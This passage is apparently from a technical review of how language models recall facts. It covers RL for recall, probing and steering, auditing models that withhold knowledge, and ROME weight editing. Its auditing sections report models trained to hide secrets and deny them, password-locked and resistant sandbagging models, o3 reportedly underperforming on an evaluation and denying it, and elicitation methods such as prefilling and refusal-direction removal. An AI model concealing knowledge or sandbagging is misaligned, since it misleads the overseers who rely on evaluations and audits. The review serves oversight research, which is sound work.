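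Thinking makes every answer slower and more expensive, including the many that the model would have got right without it. Calderon and colleagues point out that using it selectively would require the model to detect when direct recall is failing. Models that think by default may also not do so in the way that best helps recall. In *Improving Parametric Knowledge Access in Reasoning Language Models*, Ma and Hewitt (2026) instructed four such models, in their prompts, to think step by step. The models' scores on two sets of factual questions rose by an average of 0.8 percentage points. The gain is small, but the same instruction slightly lowered three of the four models' scores on mathematics, the kind of task on which developers usually train models to reason. Ma and Hewitt concluded that training could improve recall too.

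### Rewarding correct recall

They trained GPT-OSS-20B, an open model from OpenAI, on questions from TriviaQA. The model attempted each question eight times, thinking first, and a program scored each attempt:

$$r = r_{\text{answer}} + 0.1\,(f - 1).$$

Here $r_{\text{answer}}$ is 1 for an exact match with the reference answer, 0.5 if the response contains the reference along with other text, and 0 otherwise. The format term $f$ is 1 if the model marks its answer in the required way and 0 if it doesn't. Neither term measures the quality of the model's thinking. The algorithm compares each attempt with the average reward of its group, then makes the above-average attempts more probable and the below-average ones less probable. If one attempt in eight is exactly right and the others score 0, the average is 0.125, so the right attempt is 0.875 above average and each of the others is 0.125 below.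 If all eight score 0, there is no difference to learn from.

After training, exact matches on held-out TriviaQA questions rose from 36.5% to 63.6%, but much of that gain came from learning to give a bare answer in the expected form. Ma and Hewitt also used a more forgiving score, where another model extracts a single answer from the response before comparing it with the reference. That score rose from 60.1% to 70.0%, and this smaller gain is a better estimate of how much recall improved.

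Training lengthened the model's thinking on TriviaQA from an average of 94 tokens to 107 but did not visibly improve it. The trained model did often reach the right answer sooner. When asked who wrote *Plain Tales from the Hills*, for example, it immediately named Rudyard Kipling, while the original model reasoned its way to "Abdul Hamid".

The thinking may not be needed at all. Yang and colleagues trained models with a similar algorithm but allowed no thinking, and found an average relative gain of about 27%. The table shows their results for Llama 3.1 8B beside those of Ma and Hewitt, but the columns are not directly comparable. Ma and Hewitt trained only on TriviaQA, so their results on the other question sets measure transfer. Yang and colleagues trained a separate model for each set and used a language model as the grader.

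| Test set | GPT-OSS-20B, with thinking (Ma and Hewitt) | Llama 3.1 8B, without thinking (Yang and colleagues) |
|---|---|---|
| TriviaQA | 60.1% → 70.0% | 63.5% → 69.9% |
| Natural Questions | 30.7% → 34.9% | 30.2% → 46.4% |
| HotpotQA | 25.5% → 27.6% | not tested |
| PopQA | not tested | 23.5% → 31.4% |
| SimpleQA | 3.5% → 4.1% | 5.4% → 4.7% |
| StrategyQA (exact match) | 71.5% → 74.5% | not tested |

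On SimpleQA, the first change is not statistically significant and the second is a slight fall. These models almost never answer SimpleQA questions correctly, so most groups of attempts contain no correct answer to reward. The gains on the other sets are considerable, and large models benefit too. A Qwen2.5 model with 72 billion parameters improved from 34.6% to 49.6% on Natural Questions.

Ordinary fine-tuning on the right answers did much less. On Natural Questions it left Llama at 29.5%, slightly below where it started. Repeatedly fine-tuning the model on its own correct attempts brought it to 36.7%, ten points short of reinforcement learning. Yang and colleagues attribute the difference to the fact that in reinforcement learning the model learns from its own current attempts, and from the wrong ones as well as the right ones. Ma and Hewitt got an even worse result when they fine-tuned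 GPT-OSS-20B on bare answers. It scored about 26% on TriviaQA afterward, compared with 45% before fine-tuning, even with its thinking suppressed.

#### Which answers the training recovers

To find out what the training had changed, Yang and colleagues took questions that a model had failed under greedy decoding and counted how often the right answer appeared in 128 samples drawn from the model before training. Training fixed about 84% of the failures where the right answer had appeared at least 65 times, about 52% where it had appeared 9 to 16 times, and only 6 to 13% where it had never appeared.

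One or two samples from a model trained with reinforcement learning were often as good as 16 or 32 from the original model, but with 256 samples the original had largely caught up. Reinforcement learning thus mainly promotes answers the model already gave occasionally. Thinking kept its lead across 100 samples, which suggests that it also helps the model find new answers. Reinforcement learning and thinking should therefore complement each other, and Ma and Hewitt's trained model still improved slightly when told to think step by step.

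The hardest training questions were the most useful. Questions whose correct answers had never appeared in 128 samples made up about 18% of the training data, but training on them alone produced about 83% of the full gain. Over many attempts, the model occasionally produces one of these answers, and the reward then makes that answer more likely. The model learns little from easy questions because it already gets most attempts right.

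Almost all the extra work happens during training, which requires the model's weights, thousands of questions with reliable answers, and a lot of sampling. Ma and Hewitt's settings imply more than 300,000 attempts. After training, each answer takes about as much compute as before. The method suits someone who wants better recall across a whole domain, but it is excessive for fixing a few errors.

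### Choosing among many answers

If the right answer turns up only occasionally, another option is to sample many answers and select one. The simplest rule is a majority vote, but it fails when the model's most common answer is wrong. Yang and colleagues found that voting over 32 samples improved accuracy only marginally.

Models' hidden states can reveal knowledge that their answers don't, so a probe that reads those states may help choose among sampled answers. Gekhman and colleagues tried this in *Inside-Out*, sampling 1,000 answers to each question and picking the one that their probe rated most likely to be correct. Averaged over three models, this method answered 23.7% of questions correctly, compared with 21.2% for greedy decoding (a relative improvement of 12%), 22.0% for a majority vote, and 22.3% for choosing the answer to which the model gave the highest probability.

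In absolute terms, that gain was 2.5 points, and it required generating a thousand times as many answers and training a probe on about 2,000 questions with known answers. The gain varied between models, from 1 point for Gemma 2 9B to 3.3 for Llama 3 8B.

Two further results show that both the probe and the sampling limit the method. A perfect selector would have scored 44.3%, the share of questions for which the samples contained a correct answer. The probe missed many of these answers, though some may have been lucky guesses that the model had no basis for preferring. When the researchers added the reference answer to the candidates wherever the model had failed to sample it, the probe's score rose to 32.0%. A real user can't do this without already knowing the answer, but the result shows that better ways of generating candidates could help more than drawing more samples. Thinking is one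 such way, because it raises pass@k, but these figures come from models answering without it.

### Steering hidden states

A probe can also guide the model while it writes. Li, Patel and colleagues (2023), in *Inference-Time Intervention*, gave an influential early demonstration. The attention part of each layer consists of several heads that work in parallel, each contributing its own vector. The researchers trained a probe on every head to distinguish true from false answers to TruthfulQA, a set of 817 questions designed around common misconceptions. They selected the 48 heads with the most accurate probes and shifted the output $z$ of each one at every token:

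$$z' = z + \alpha\,\sigma\,\theta.$$

The vector $\theta$ points from the head's average output on false answers to its average output on true ones, $\sigma$ is the standard deviation of the head's outputs along that direction, and $\alpha$ sets the strength of the shift. The model's weights don't need to change, and the shift adds almost no computation when the model runs.

For Alpaca, a model fine-tuned to follow instructions, this doubled a score that combines truthfulness with informativeness, from 32.5% to 65.1%. Informativeness matters because a model can avoid every falsehood by saying "I have no comment". Li and colleagues found that stronger interventions produced more such replies, and that beyond a certain strength the combined score fell.

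In one comparison, prompting improved the score more than steering did. With directions found from only 5% of the questions, steering raised the score of the base model LLaMA 7B from 30.5% to 43.5%. Putting worked examples from the same small set in the prompt raised it to 49.5% without access to hidden states, and combining the two methods raised it to 51.4%.

It is also unclear how much of this is recall. TruthfulQA tests whether a model repeats popular errors, which is a different problem from failing to remember an author's name. When Li and colleagues applied the same directions to ordinary factual questions, they tested only whether the model preferred the right answer to a plausible false one. The share of questions on which it did rose from 46.6% to 51.3% on Natural Questions and from 89.6% to 91.1% on TriviaQA.

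In later tests by Simhi and colleagues, steering left most errors in place. Truth probes also transfer poorly between tasks, so it is doubtful that one set of directions will work across subjects. The evidence is stronger for thinking and reinforcement learning as remedies for failed recall.

### How the way a fact was learned limits recall

All these methods assume that the model has stored the fact in a form it can retrieve when asked the question. In *Physics of Language Models*, Allen-Zhu and Li (2023) showed that this assumption can fail even when a model has memorised a text perfectly. With a model trained on the web, nobody can be sure whether it learned a fact from an article or from a similar question, so Allen-Zhu and Li invented 100,000 people and trained small models from scratch on their biographies. Each biography had six sentences in a fixed order, giving the person's birth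 date, birth city, university, subject, employer and place of work. They then fine-tuned the models on questions about half the people and tested them on the other half. The models had been trained on the biographies of the people in the second half, but not on any questions about them.

With one biography per person, a model could reproduce the biographies almost flawlessly but answered only 9.7% of the test questions correctly. Larger models and different fine-tuning settings did not fix this. Accuracy rose to 96.6% with five biographies per person that gave the same facts in different words and with the sentences shuffled. Varying only the wording brought accuracy to 41%, and reordering the same sentences five times brought it to 70%.

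Probes on the hidden states suggest why. In the model trained on single biographies, a probe could hardly predict a person's employer until the word just before the employer's name. The model seems to have tied the employer to all the preceding text, something like "born on 2 October 1996, studied communications at MIT, therefore works at Meta". A question that gives only the person's name lacks that text. In the model trained on varied biographies, a probe could predict all six facts almost perfectly soon after the name. The only fact the first model could sometimes give was the birth date (33% of the time), which always came first after the name.

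Two other changes made the facts accessible. Mixing questions about half the people into the original training, rather than leaving them for fine-tuning, gave 86.6% accuracy on the other half, even with only one biography per person. Adding 100,000 "celebrities" with five varied biographies each raised accuracy on people with only one biography from 4.4% to 86.8%. Seeing some people described in many ways apparently taught the model to attach facts to names in general. Adding ordinary text from Wikipedia and books did not have this effect.

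These models were trained only on biographies, so the result may be less severe for a model already trained on broader text. In *Rote Learning Considered Useful*, Wu, Das and colleagues (2025) tested eight pretrained models with 1 to 14 billion parameters. They trained the models to memorise invented pairs, such as a person and that person's mother, joined by a meaningless token instead of words. Afterwards, a 1.5-billion-parameter Qwen model answered ordinary questions with 36% accuracy. One pass of fine-tuning on 50 of the pairs, with a single wording that gave the token its meaning, raised accuracy to 76% on pairs it had not seen in that wording. More thorough memorisation improved the results.

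This result is compatible with Allen-Zhu and Li's, even though the models had seen each fact in only one form, if what matters is whether the fact is attached to its subject. Varied wording is one way to attach it. Here, only the token stood between the two names, so a model was very likely to attach the second name to the first without varied wording.

#### Reconciling storage limits with the 2026 results

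The 2026 findings fit this picture. A model trained on only one biography of each person would pass the encoding test of Calderon and colleagues, which supplies the original text, but fail the direct question, so its errors would count as recall failures. Rare facts, which a model has probably read in few different forms, are also the ones that frontier models most often encode but fail to recall.

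Thinking and reinforcement learning recover many of these facts, although fine-tuning recovered few of the biographies, and the difference must be partly due to the training data. The web describes most well-known things in many ways, and the celebrity result suggests that this variety also helps with obscure things described in a similar style. Reinforcement learning also works mostly on answers that a model already gives occasionally, and does little for those it never gives.

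Thinking may help because it lets a model first write down related facts, which may rebuild some of the context in which it learned the answer, as Gemini did with the kings of Nepal. This would explain why, in Calderon and colleagues' study, thinking raised Gemini 3 Pro's recall of encoded facts by 20.1 points for rare facts but only 11.3 for popular ones. A simple test of this conjecture would be to let Allen-Zhu and Li's biography models, which had to answer at once, recite what they have stored about a person before answering.

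### Absent facts and false ones

When a model hasn't stored a fact, thinking occasionally helps it infer the answer or make a good guess, but it helps with far fewer of these facts than with encoded ones. Thinking can also do harm, because a model with nothing relevant to recall may invent related facts and base a wrong answer on them. Absent facts may partly explain why reinforcement learning failed on SimpleQA, because the models were fairly small and the questions obscure. However, the result would be the same if the models had stored the answers but couldn't recall them in any sample.

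Correcting a stored falsehood is a different problem from recalling a stored fact. Ma and Hewitt suggest that a model might recall Canberra as Australia's capital by reasoning through the country's major cities and the idea of a purpose-built capital. That could work if the model stores the right answer but outputs Sydney. If it has stored only Sydney, reasoning cannot retrieve the right answer, and a majority vote will choose Sydney more reliably than a single sample would. A probe cannot favour Canberra unless the hidden states contain some sign that it is correct. Reinforcement learning could correct the error if the model happened to guess Canberra during training, but the correction would then come from the grader's answer key.

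These predictions follow from how the methods work, but none of the studies tested them on facts that a model was known to store incorrectly. The closest test is TruthfulQA, whose questions invite popular misconceptions. Steering helped there, presumably because the models had learned the correct answer as well as the misconception. If a model has learned only the misconception, someone has to supply the correct answer.

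## Drawing out knowledge a model has been trained to withhold

An auditor may want to find out what a model has inferred about its users, or which flaws it found in a piece of code but left out of its report. The auditor has to elicit this information, because editing requires already having an answer to supply. Even a correct guess wouldn't help. If the auditor writes "the user is a woman" into the model, the model will give that answer whether or not it had already inferred it.

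### Searching for truth without labels

Training a probe normally requires questions with known answers. *Discovering Latent Knowledge in Language Models Without Supervision* (Burns, Ye et al., 2022) introduces contrast-consistent search (CCS), a method intended to work without known answers. CCS writes out each yes-no question twice, once with the answer "Yes" and once with "No". One of the two texts must be true and the other false, and CCS looks for a direction in the model's hidden states that separates them.

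The most obvious difference between the texts is their last word. To remove it, the researchers subtract the average hidden state of all the "Yes" texts from each "Yes" text, and do the same for the "No" texts. A linear probe then converts each result into a probability that the text is true, $p^+$ for "Yes" and $p^-$ for "No". Training adjusts the probe to minimise the following loss, averaged over all questions:

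$$L = \underbrace{\big[p^+ - (1 - p^-)\big]^2}_{\text{consistency}} + \underbrace{\min(p^+, p^-)^2}_{\text{confidence}}$$

The consistency loss is zero when the two probabilities add up to one. A probe could achieve that by always answering 0.5, so the confidence loss penalises any probe that doesn't push one of the probabilities towards zero. Suppose the question is whether Canberra is the capital of Australia. Four possible probes would score as follows:

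| $p^+$ | $p^-$ | Consistency loss | Confidence loss | Total |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.9 | 0.2 | 0.01 | 0.04 | 0.05 |
| 0.5 | 0.5 | 0 | 0.25 | 0.25 |
| 0.9 | 0.9 | 0.64 | 0.81 | 1.45 |
| 0.2 | 0.9 | 0.01 | 0.04 | 0.05 |

The final prediction averages $p^+$ and $1 - p^-$. This gives 0.85 ("Yes") for the probe in the top row and 0.15 ("No") for the one in the bottom row. Both probes have the same loss, so CCS can find a direction without showing which end means "true". In their tests, Burns and colleagues used whichever reading gave the higher accuracy.

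CCS answered 71.2% of questions correctly, averaged over five models and ten datasets. Using the models' output probabilities, corrected for any general bias towards one answer, gave 67.2%, and a probe trained on the correct answers gave 83.7%. Several of the datasets contained questions about the sentiment or topic of a text, so these results are only partly about stored facts.

In an experiment that came closer to an audit, Burns and colleagues put wrongly answered questions at the start of the prompt, and the accuracy of one model, UnifiedQA, fell from 80.4% to 70.9%. The accuracy of CCS on the same model stayed above 82%. However, correctly answered questions had a similar effect, so the unusual prompt may have just confused the model. They did not test any model that was actively lying.

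#### What the direction may track instead

*Challenges with unsupervised LLM knowledge discovery* (Farquhar, Varma and colleagues, 2023) proved that the loss does not single out truth. For any yes-or-no property $h$ of a question, such as whether it contains a certain word, a probe with $p^+ = h$ and $p^- = 1 - h$ is perfectly consistent and perfectly confident, so its loss is zero. The proof shows only that such probes exist. Training might never find them, and a linear probe might be unable to represent them.

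The problem also arises in practice. Farquhar and colleagues asked the 70-billion-parameter model Chinchilla whether film reviews were positive, and added either "Banana" or "Shed" at random to the end of each prompt. The CCS probes' accuracy on sentiment fell to chance, and many of them identified the random word perfectly. In another version, the prompt included the opinion of a character called Alice, and the probes predicted her opinion instead of the review's sentiment.

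The Alice case is more worrying for an auditor because a model can represent what a developer, a government or a user believes, and that belief may be more prominent in its hidden states than the truth. *Cluster-norm for Unsupervised Probing of Knowledge* (2024) traces this difficulty to the normalisation step, which removes the most prominent difference between the paired texts but cannot guarantee that the next most prominent one is knowledge.

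CCS did well with ordinary prompts in both studies. But an auditor cannot tell from the loss whether it has worked, and would have to check the direction against questions with known answers, which CCS was supposed to make unnecessary.

### Models trained to keep a secret

To measure how well a technique uncovers secrets, researchers need a model whose secret they already know. They usually train one, called a model organism. Cywiński and colleagues built three families. Their Taboo models give hints about a secret word, such as "gold", but never say it. Another model receives an encoded instruction with each question, such as to reply in Polish, and follows it while refusing to reveal it. The User Gender models answer as if the user were a woman (or, in another version, a man) and deny knowing the user's gender.

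In the auditing game, a smaller language model plays the auditor. It is given a prompt, the response, and the output of an elicitation technique, and it guesses the secret. It gets one guess at the word or the gender and five at the instruction. The researchers score the best of the five by how close it is in meaning to the actual instruction.

Black-box techniques use only the model's input and output text. They include prefilling, in which the tester writes the start of the model's response, and persona sampling, in which the model writes the user's side of the conversation. White-box techniques read the model's hidden states. The logit lens converts hidden states from an intermediate layer into next-token predictions. A similar method compares hidden states with the vectors for individual tokens, and a sparse autoencoder breaks them down into features that researchers can describe in words.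 The table shows the results when the prompt asked for the secret directly. For gender, random guessing would score 50%.

| What the auditor received | Secret word (% correct) | Encoded instruction (similarity, 0–100) | User's gender (% correct) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Prompt and response only | 1.1 | 13.4 | 50.5 |
| Responses after adding noise to hidden states | 1.4 | 16.8 | 57.1 |
| Logit lens | 4.1 | 21.4 | 66.2 |
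| Token similarity | 2.8 | 52.2 | 57.9 |
| Descriptions of autoencoder features | 1.4 | 26.3 | 87.0 |
| Prefilling | 4.3 | 95.9 | 95.5 |
| Persona sampling | 7.2 | 96.8 | 97.7 |

The black-box techniques were clearly best on two of the secrets. Nothing worked well on the secret word, though combining techniques helped. Cywiński and colleagues attribute the poor results to training that strongly suppresses one particular English word. The best white-box technique depended on the secret, which is a problem for an auditor who doesn't know what kind of secret to expect.

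White-box techniques did much better on the secret word when the prompt asked for a hint. Three of them raised the auditor's success from 42% to about 85%. A model has to use the word to give a hint, but it can refuse a direct question without using it, in which case the hidden states may not contain the word. Burns and colleagues noted that CCS similarly requires the model to be actively evaluating whether the text is true.

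The first draft of the study overstated the white-box results. The researchers had trained Taboo and User Gender on little besides the models' secrets, which left unusually strong traces in the hidden states. They later mixed in ten times as much unrelated conversation to reduce this effect.

### Facts that censored models withhold

The Chinese models that Casademunt and colleagues studied are somewhat less artificial, because their developers trained them to censor for reasons unrelated to the research. For their benchmark, the researchers generated 960 questions on 12 sensitive topics and kept the 100 that Qwen3-32B answered least accurately. They used ten to tune the techniques and the other 90 to test them. An uncensored model, GPT-4.1-mini, supplied more than 1,500 facts that good answers would contain, and a different model checked those facts.

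Each model answered every question ten times. In the table, a fact counts as stated if the model gave it correctly more often than it contradicted the fact, and as contradicted if the reverse was true. Most of the remaining facts never came up in the answers.

| Technique | Qwen3-32B: stated | Qwen3-32B: contradicted | Qwen3-VL-8B: stated | Qwen3-VL-8B: contradicted |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 68.8% | 22.2% | 26.5% | 43.8% |
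| Instruction to be truthful | 76.1% | 19.6% | 26.9% | 42.0% |
| Prefilling | 77.4% | 14.7% | 36.7% | 36.2% |
| Persona sampling | 53.6% | 21.0% | 18.4% | 20.7% |
| Text completion outside the chat format | 85.1% | 7.5% | 60.9% | 22.1% |
| Examples in the prompt | 85.9% | 8.3% | 49.7% | 37.9% |
| Steering towards truthfulness | 84.9% | 9.9% | 39.5% | 37.0% |
| Removing the refusal direction from the weights | 85.7% | 9.0% | 42.5% | 38.0% |
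| Fine-tuning on honesty about other topics | 77.3% | 16.6% | 73.2% | 20.2% |
| GPT-4.1-mini, for comparison | 97.8% | 0.8% | 97.8% | 0.8% |

None of the techniques used material about the censored topics, so the extra facts must have come from the models. Two of the black-box techniques also worked on much larger models. Adding examples to the prompt raised the share of facts that appeared in DeepSeek-R1's responses from 26% to 92%, and text completion raised the share for Qwen3.5-397B from 39.5% to 80.5%.

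Some of these techniques may work by disrupting the concealment rather than encouraging honesty. Examples of ordinary conversation unrelated to truthfulness also made responses more honest, as did fine-tuning on a standard set of instructions and responses. Techniques that work this way could fail on a model with more robust concealment.

#### What remains false

No technique eliminated the falsehoods. With text completion, 17% of Qwen3-32B's responses and 29% of the smaller model's still contradicted at least one fact, compared with 4% for GPT-4.1-mini. Getting a model to stop refusing can also increase falsehoods. Removing the refusal direction cut the smaller model's refusals from 18% to under 1%, but the share of its responses containing a falsehood rose from 45% to 58%.

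An auditor who lacks a list of facts needs help deciding which of a model's responses to believe. One option is to show the model its own response as if another model had written it, and ask whether the response is accurate. When Qwen3-32B judged responses it had given without coaxing, its balanced accuracy (the average of its accuracy on truthful and on untruthful responses) was 86%. GPT-4.1-mini scored 92%. Asking a model to confess worked less well, and the smaller model did worse than chance. Probes trained on unrelated true and false instructions scored 71% and 83% on the two models.

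These figures probably overstate somewhat how well the method works, because the researchers left out responses on which their measures of honesty disagreed. They also tested the method on ordinary responses, but an auditor would need it most for elicited ones.

### Abilities behind a password

A model can also conceal a skill by deliberately underperforming, which is called sandbagging. This matters because developers use tests of dangerous abilities to decide which safeguards a model needs. Greenblatt, Roger and colleagues (2024) created an early test for sandbagging in *Stress-Testing Capability Elicitation With Password-Locked Models*. They trained models to perform well when the prompt contained a password and to imitate a much weaker model otherwise. The password lets researchers confirm that the ability is still there before trying to recover it without the password.

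Fine-tuning on a single good demonstration often recovered most of the hidden performance on tasks with long answers, such as programming. One program is far too little to teach a model to code, so this is good evidence that fine-tuning restored an existing ability. Multiple-choice questions took a few hundred demonstrations. Demonstrations in one subject usually recovered performance in others too, even when each subject had its own password.

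The results were weaker without good demonstrations. Training on a mediocre model's answers recovered only part of the ability. Reinforcement learning often worked, but it failed when the locked model almost never produced a correct answer to reward. These limits matter for future audits, because people may be unable to demonstrate skills that exceed their own.

A later exercise shows that recovering a hidden ability is easier than detecting that a model is hiding one. In *Auditing Games for Sandbagging* (Taylor, Black and colleagues, 2025), a red team at the UK AI Security Institute and its partners prepared five models, two of which sandbagged, and a blue team had to identify them. The blue team classified one model correctly using prompting, transcripts and probes, and two once it could also train the models. Training on one correct demonstration restored the full performance of both sandbagging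 models, though demonstrations from other tasks did not work. Training on a correct demonstration sometimes improved the honest models as well, so an improvement did not prove that a model had been sandbagging.

Several studies try to unlock models through their hidden states. *A Causal Model for Locating and Unlocking Sandbagging in Model Organisms* (2026) compares 48 test models in honest and locked conditions. For several of its models, *Reference-Grafting Matches Fine-Tuning at Eliciting Sandbagged Capabilities* (2026) uses hidden states recorded with the password present as the reference. *Eliciting sandbagged LLM capability via structural interventions on attention-head functional networks* (2026) points out that an evaluator who knows the password doesn't need elicitation, so it builds its comparison from a partly unlocked response instead.

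#### A model built to resist

If a few rounds of prompting can make a test model reveal what it withholds, an elicitation technique's success on that model shows little about how well the technique works. Finke, Bhatnagar and colleagues (2026), in *Towards Robust Model Organisms for Eliciting Latent Knowledge*, therefore trained a model to keep withholding knowledge under repeated questioning and after further fine-tuning. Its task is to find security flaws in code, but it reports only the flaws that a weaker model would also find and withholds the harder ones. The table shows how often it and two comparison models reported the harder flaws.

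| Model | Ordinary request | Ten rounds of questioning | After fine-tuning on unrelated chat | After fine-tuning on the weaker model's answers |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Original model | 71.2% | 76.5% | 32.0% | 23.5% |
| Password-locked model | 0.7% | 39.2% | 31.4% | 61.4% |
| Resistant model | 0.0% | 0.0% | 3.3% | 7.8% |

The two fine-tuning columns are hard to interpret because the same training also damaged the original model, so the most it could recover was low. The resistance also has limits, since the resistant model reported 40% of the hard flaws after eight times as much training on unrelated chat. Finke and colleagues did not try white-box techniques or a stronger method by Ryd and colleagues, which combines a weak model's demonstrations with reinforcement learning. That method reportedly recovered almost all the hidden performance of earlier password-locked models.

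In its thinking, the resistant model still named the hard flaws about as often as the original did. This confirms it kept the knowledge, but it also means anyone allowed to read the thinking could catch the model withholding it.

### Translating hidden states into text

Reading a model's written reasoning may become less useful. *Interpretability team priorities update* (Lindsey, 2026), a note from Anthropic, reports that Claude Mythos 5.2 is much better than earlier Claude models at solving problems without writing out its reasoning. This makes it more urgent to read the hidden states directly.

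*Natural Language Autoencoders Produce Unsupervised Explanations of LLM Activations* (Fraser-Taliente, Kantamneni and colleagues, May 2026) introduced one way to draw out withheld knowledge. One copy of the model turns a hidden state into a written description, and another tries to reconstruct the hidden state from that description. Training rewards the pair for accurate reconstruction. Unlike with a probe, the auditor doesn't have to decide in advance what to look for. In an audit of Claude Opus 4.6 before its release, the method revealed cases in which the model believed it was being evaluated but did not say so.

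The training does not directly reward true descriptions, though, so a description could help with reconstruction and still get details wrong. A commentary on the method, *What Claude Thinks But Doesn't Say*, warns that the descriptions can contain false claims and vary with the layer. It recommends that auditors look for repeated themes and confirm them by other means. Fraser-Taliente and colleagues checked their findings about Claude Opus 4.6 with independent methods.

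### From trained secrets to spontaneous concealment

Most of this evidence comes from models that researchers trained to conceal something specific, and there is reason to doubt that it applies to models that conceal on their own. A technique's success on one kind of concealment was a poor guide to its success on another. Persona sampling worked best on all three secrets that Cywiński and colleagues trained models to keep, but on both censored Qwen3 models it revealed fewer facts than ordinary questions did. This may be because brief fine-tuning ties secrecy to the model's role as assistant, while the developers' censorship depends less on that role.

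Greenblatt and colleagues trained small models on a toy task. Models locked from the start of training needed two to four times as many demonstrations to unlock as those locked later by fine-tuning. All of them eventually unlocked, which is some evidence that the main result doesn't depend entirely on superficial locks.

The censored models are more realistic, but they conceal certain topics because their developers trained them to, and nothing in the study suggests they have goals of their own. Even Finke and colleagues' resistant model describes itself as following a policy. Taylor and colleagues suggest that a model that worked out for itself what to hide might be easier to catch if it wrote down its plans, or harder if it adapted to the auditor's methods.

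Success on these test models is therefore weak evidence that a technique would work on such a model, but failure on an easy test model is a good reason to doubt that it would. Cywiński and colleagues cite a more natural case, in which OpenAI's o3 deliberately underperformed on a fictional evaluation and then denied it. Such cases are hard to turn into a benchmark because researchers can't score a technique without knowing what the model knew, and they can usually be sure of that only when they planted the secret themselves.

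## Rewriting a fact in the weights with ROME, MEMIT and AlphaEdit

When a model never stored the right answer, someone who knows it and has access to the weights can try to write it in. Fine-tuning the model on the new fact can do this, but it often changes answers about related subjects too. Locate-then-edit methods are meant to be more precise. They identify the weights thought to store the fact and directly calculate a change to them. ROME edits a single fact, MEMIT edits thousands at once, and AlphaEdit is designed for a series of edits made over time. All three change the same kind of matrix, which researchers chose partly because of an experiment called causal tracing.

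### Causal tracing

Causal tracing estimates how much each hidden state contributes when a model recalls a fact. Meng and colleagues run the model three times on a prompt such as "The Space Needle is in downtown". In the first run, they save all the hidden states. In the second, they add random noise to the vectors for "The Space Needle" before the first layer, which hides the subject from the model and usually makes it answer wrongly. In the third, they add the same noise but restore one saved hidden state to its original place and let the model continue from there. If the correct answer, "Seattle", becomes more probable than in the second run, that hidden state carried information the model needed.

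Let $P_*(o)$ be the probability of the correct object $o$ in the noisy run. The effect of restoring the hidden state $h_i^{(l)}$ of token $i$ at layer $l$ is then

$$\text{effect}(i,l) = P_{*,\,\text{restored } h_i^{(l)}}(o) - P_*(o).$$

Repeating the third run for every token and layer maps where the fact becomes available. In a Space Needle example from *Does Localization Inform Editing?* (Hase, Bansal and colleagues, 2023), the noise cut the model's probability for "Seattle" from 0.923 to 0.001.

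Meng and colleagues traced 1,000 facts in GPT-2 XL, a model with 1.5 billion parameters. Adding noise to the embeddings of the subject's name lowered the probability of the right answer by 18.6 percentage points on average. Restoring one hidden state at layer 15, at the last token of the name, recovered 8.7 points, nearly half of the loss. Hidden states at the end of the prompt also mattered in the last layers, as expected, since the model is about to answer there.

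The result at the subject's last token was new. The hidden state at a token can depend only on that token and the ones before it, so in this prompt the state at the end of "Space Needle" cannot depend on "is in downtown". The model therefore seems to retrieve facts about the subject before it processes the words that specify which fact is needed.

To find which part of the layers does this, the researchers restored feed-forward outputs and attention outputs separately. At the subject's last token, restoring feed-forward outputs recovered up to 6.6 points, and restoring attention outputs only 1.6. They also restored hidden states while keeping the feed-forward outputs at that token fixed at their noisy values. Restoring states in the lowest layers then had little effect, which suggests that those states influence the answer through the feed-forward parts of the layers above them.

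From this, Meng and colleagues proposed that the feed-forward parts of the middle layers take in a representation of the subject and add facts about it to the hidden state. Attention in later layers then copies the relevant information to the end of the prompt. Researchers usually restore the feed-forward outputs of several adjacent layers together, which makes the map less precise. The map also shows where information appears while the model runs, which is not necessarily where an edit to the weights will work best.

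### The feed-forward matrix as a store of keys and values

To change the weights, an editor needs an account of how they produce the fact. ROME and its successors treat the second of the two matrices in a layer's feed-forward part, $W$, as a memory. The vector that enters $W$ is a key $k$, which represents the subject, and the vector that comes out is a value $v = Wk$, which represents facts about the subject. (These keys and values have nothing to do with the ones in attention.)

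Suppose the columns of a matrix $K$ are the keys a model uses and the columns of $V$ are the corresponding values. Assume also that pretraining found the $W$ that minimizes the squared error between $WK$ and $V$. Nobody can check this assumption directly because $K$ and $V$ are unknown, but it turns editing into a linear algebra problem with an exact solution.

Editing one fact can damage others because adding a matrix $\Delta$ to $W$ changes the output for every key $k$ by $\Delta k$. A model has many more keys than its vectors have dimensions, so the keys overlap, and a change that gives the Space Needle a new city will usually shift the outputs for other buildings too. The three methods differ mainly in how they limit this side effect.

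### How ROME writes one fact

Take again the user of ROME (Rank-One Model Editing) who wants the model to place the Space Needle in Paris.

ROME first computes the subject's key, $k_*$. It runs the model on texts that end in "Space Needle" and records the vector entering $W$ at the subject's last token. Because that vector depends slightly on the preceding words, ROME averages it over about 50 short passages that the model generates.

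Next, it looks for a value $v_*$ that will make the model answer "Paris". No weights change at this stage. The algorithm replaces the output of the feed-forward part at that token with a trial vector $z$, and adjusts $z$ by gradient descent to minimise

$$\frac{1}{N}\sum_{j=1}^{N} -\log P_z\big(o_* \mid x_j + p\big) \;+\; D_{\mathrm{KL}}\big(P_z(\cdot \mid p') \,\big\|\, P(\cdot \mid p')\big).$$

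The first term is small when the model gives the new object $o_*$ a high probability after the prompt $p$, preceded by various passages $x_j$. The second term compares the model's predictions before and after the replacement for a prompt $p'$ of the form "Space Needle is a". It penalises vectors that change what kind of thing the model predicts the Space Needle to be.

Finally, ROME changes $W$ so that $k_*$ produces $v_*$, while disturbing the other stored pairs as little as possible. In symbols, it minimises $\|W'K - V\|^2$ subject to $W'k_* = v_*$. Let $C = KK^\top$, which summarises how strongly the keys of ordinary text use each direction. The original matrix satisfies $WC = VK^\top$. Imposing the constraint adds a term, so the new matrix satisfies $W'C = VK^\top + \Lambda k_*^\top$ for some vector $\Lambda$. Subtracting one equation from the other gives

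$$W' = W + \Lambda\,(C^{-1}k_*)^\top, \qquad \Lambda = \frac{v_* - Wk_*}{(C^{-1}k_*)^\top k_*}.$$

The numerator of $\Lambda$ is the difference between the value the user wants and the value the model currently produces. The change is a column vector times a row vector, which is a matrix of rank one, so the method is called Rank-One Model Editing (ROME). Although $K$ is unknown, the formula needs only $C$, which Meng and colleagues estimate once from Wikipedia text and reuse.

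#### A worked update

Real keys have thousands of dimensions, but two are enough to show what $C$ does. Suppose that ordinary text produces the key $(1,0)$ four times and the key $(0,1)$ once, so that

$$W = \begin{pmatrix}1&0\\0&1\end{pmatrix}, \qquad C = \begin{pmatrix}4&0\\0&1\end{pmatrix}, \qquad k_* = \begin{pmatrix}1\\1\end{pmatrix}, \qquad v_* = \begin{pmatrix}3\\1\end{pmatrix}.$$

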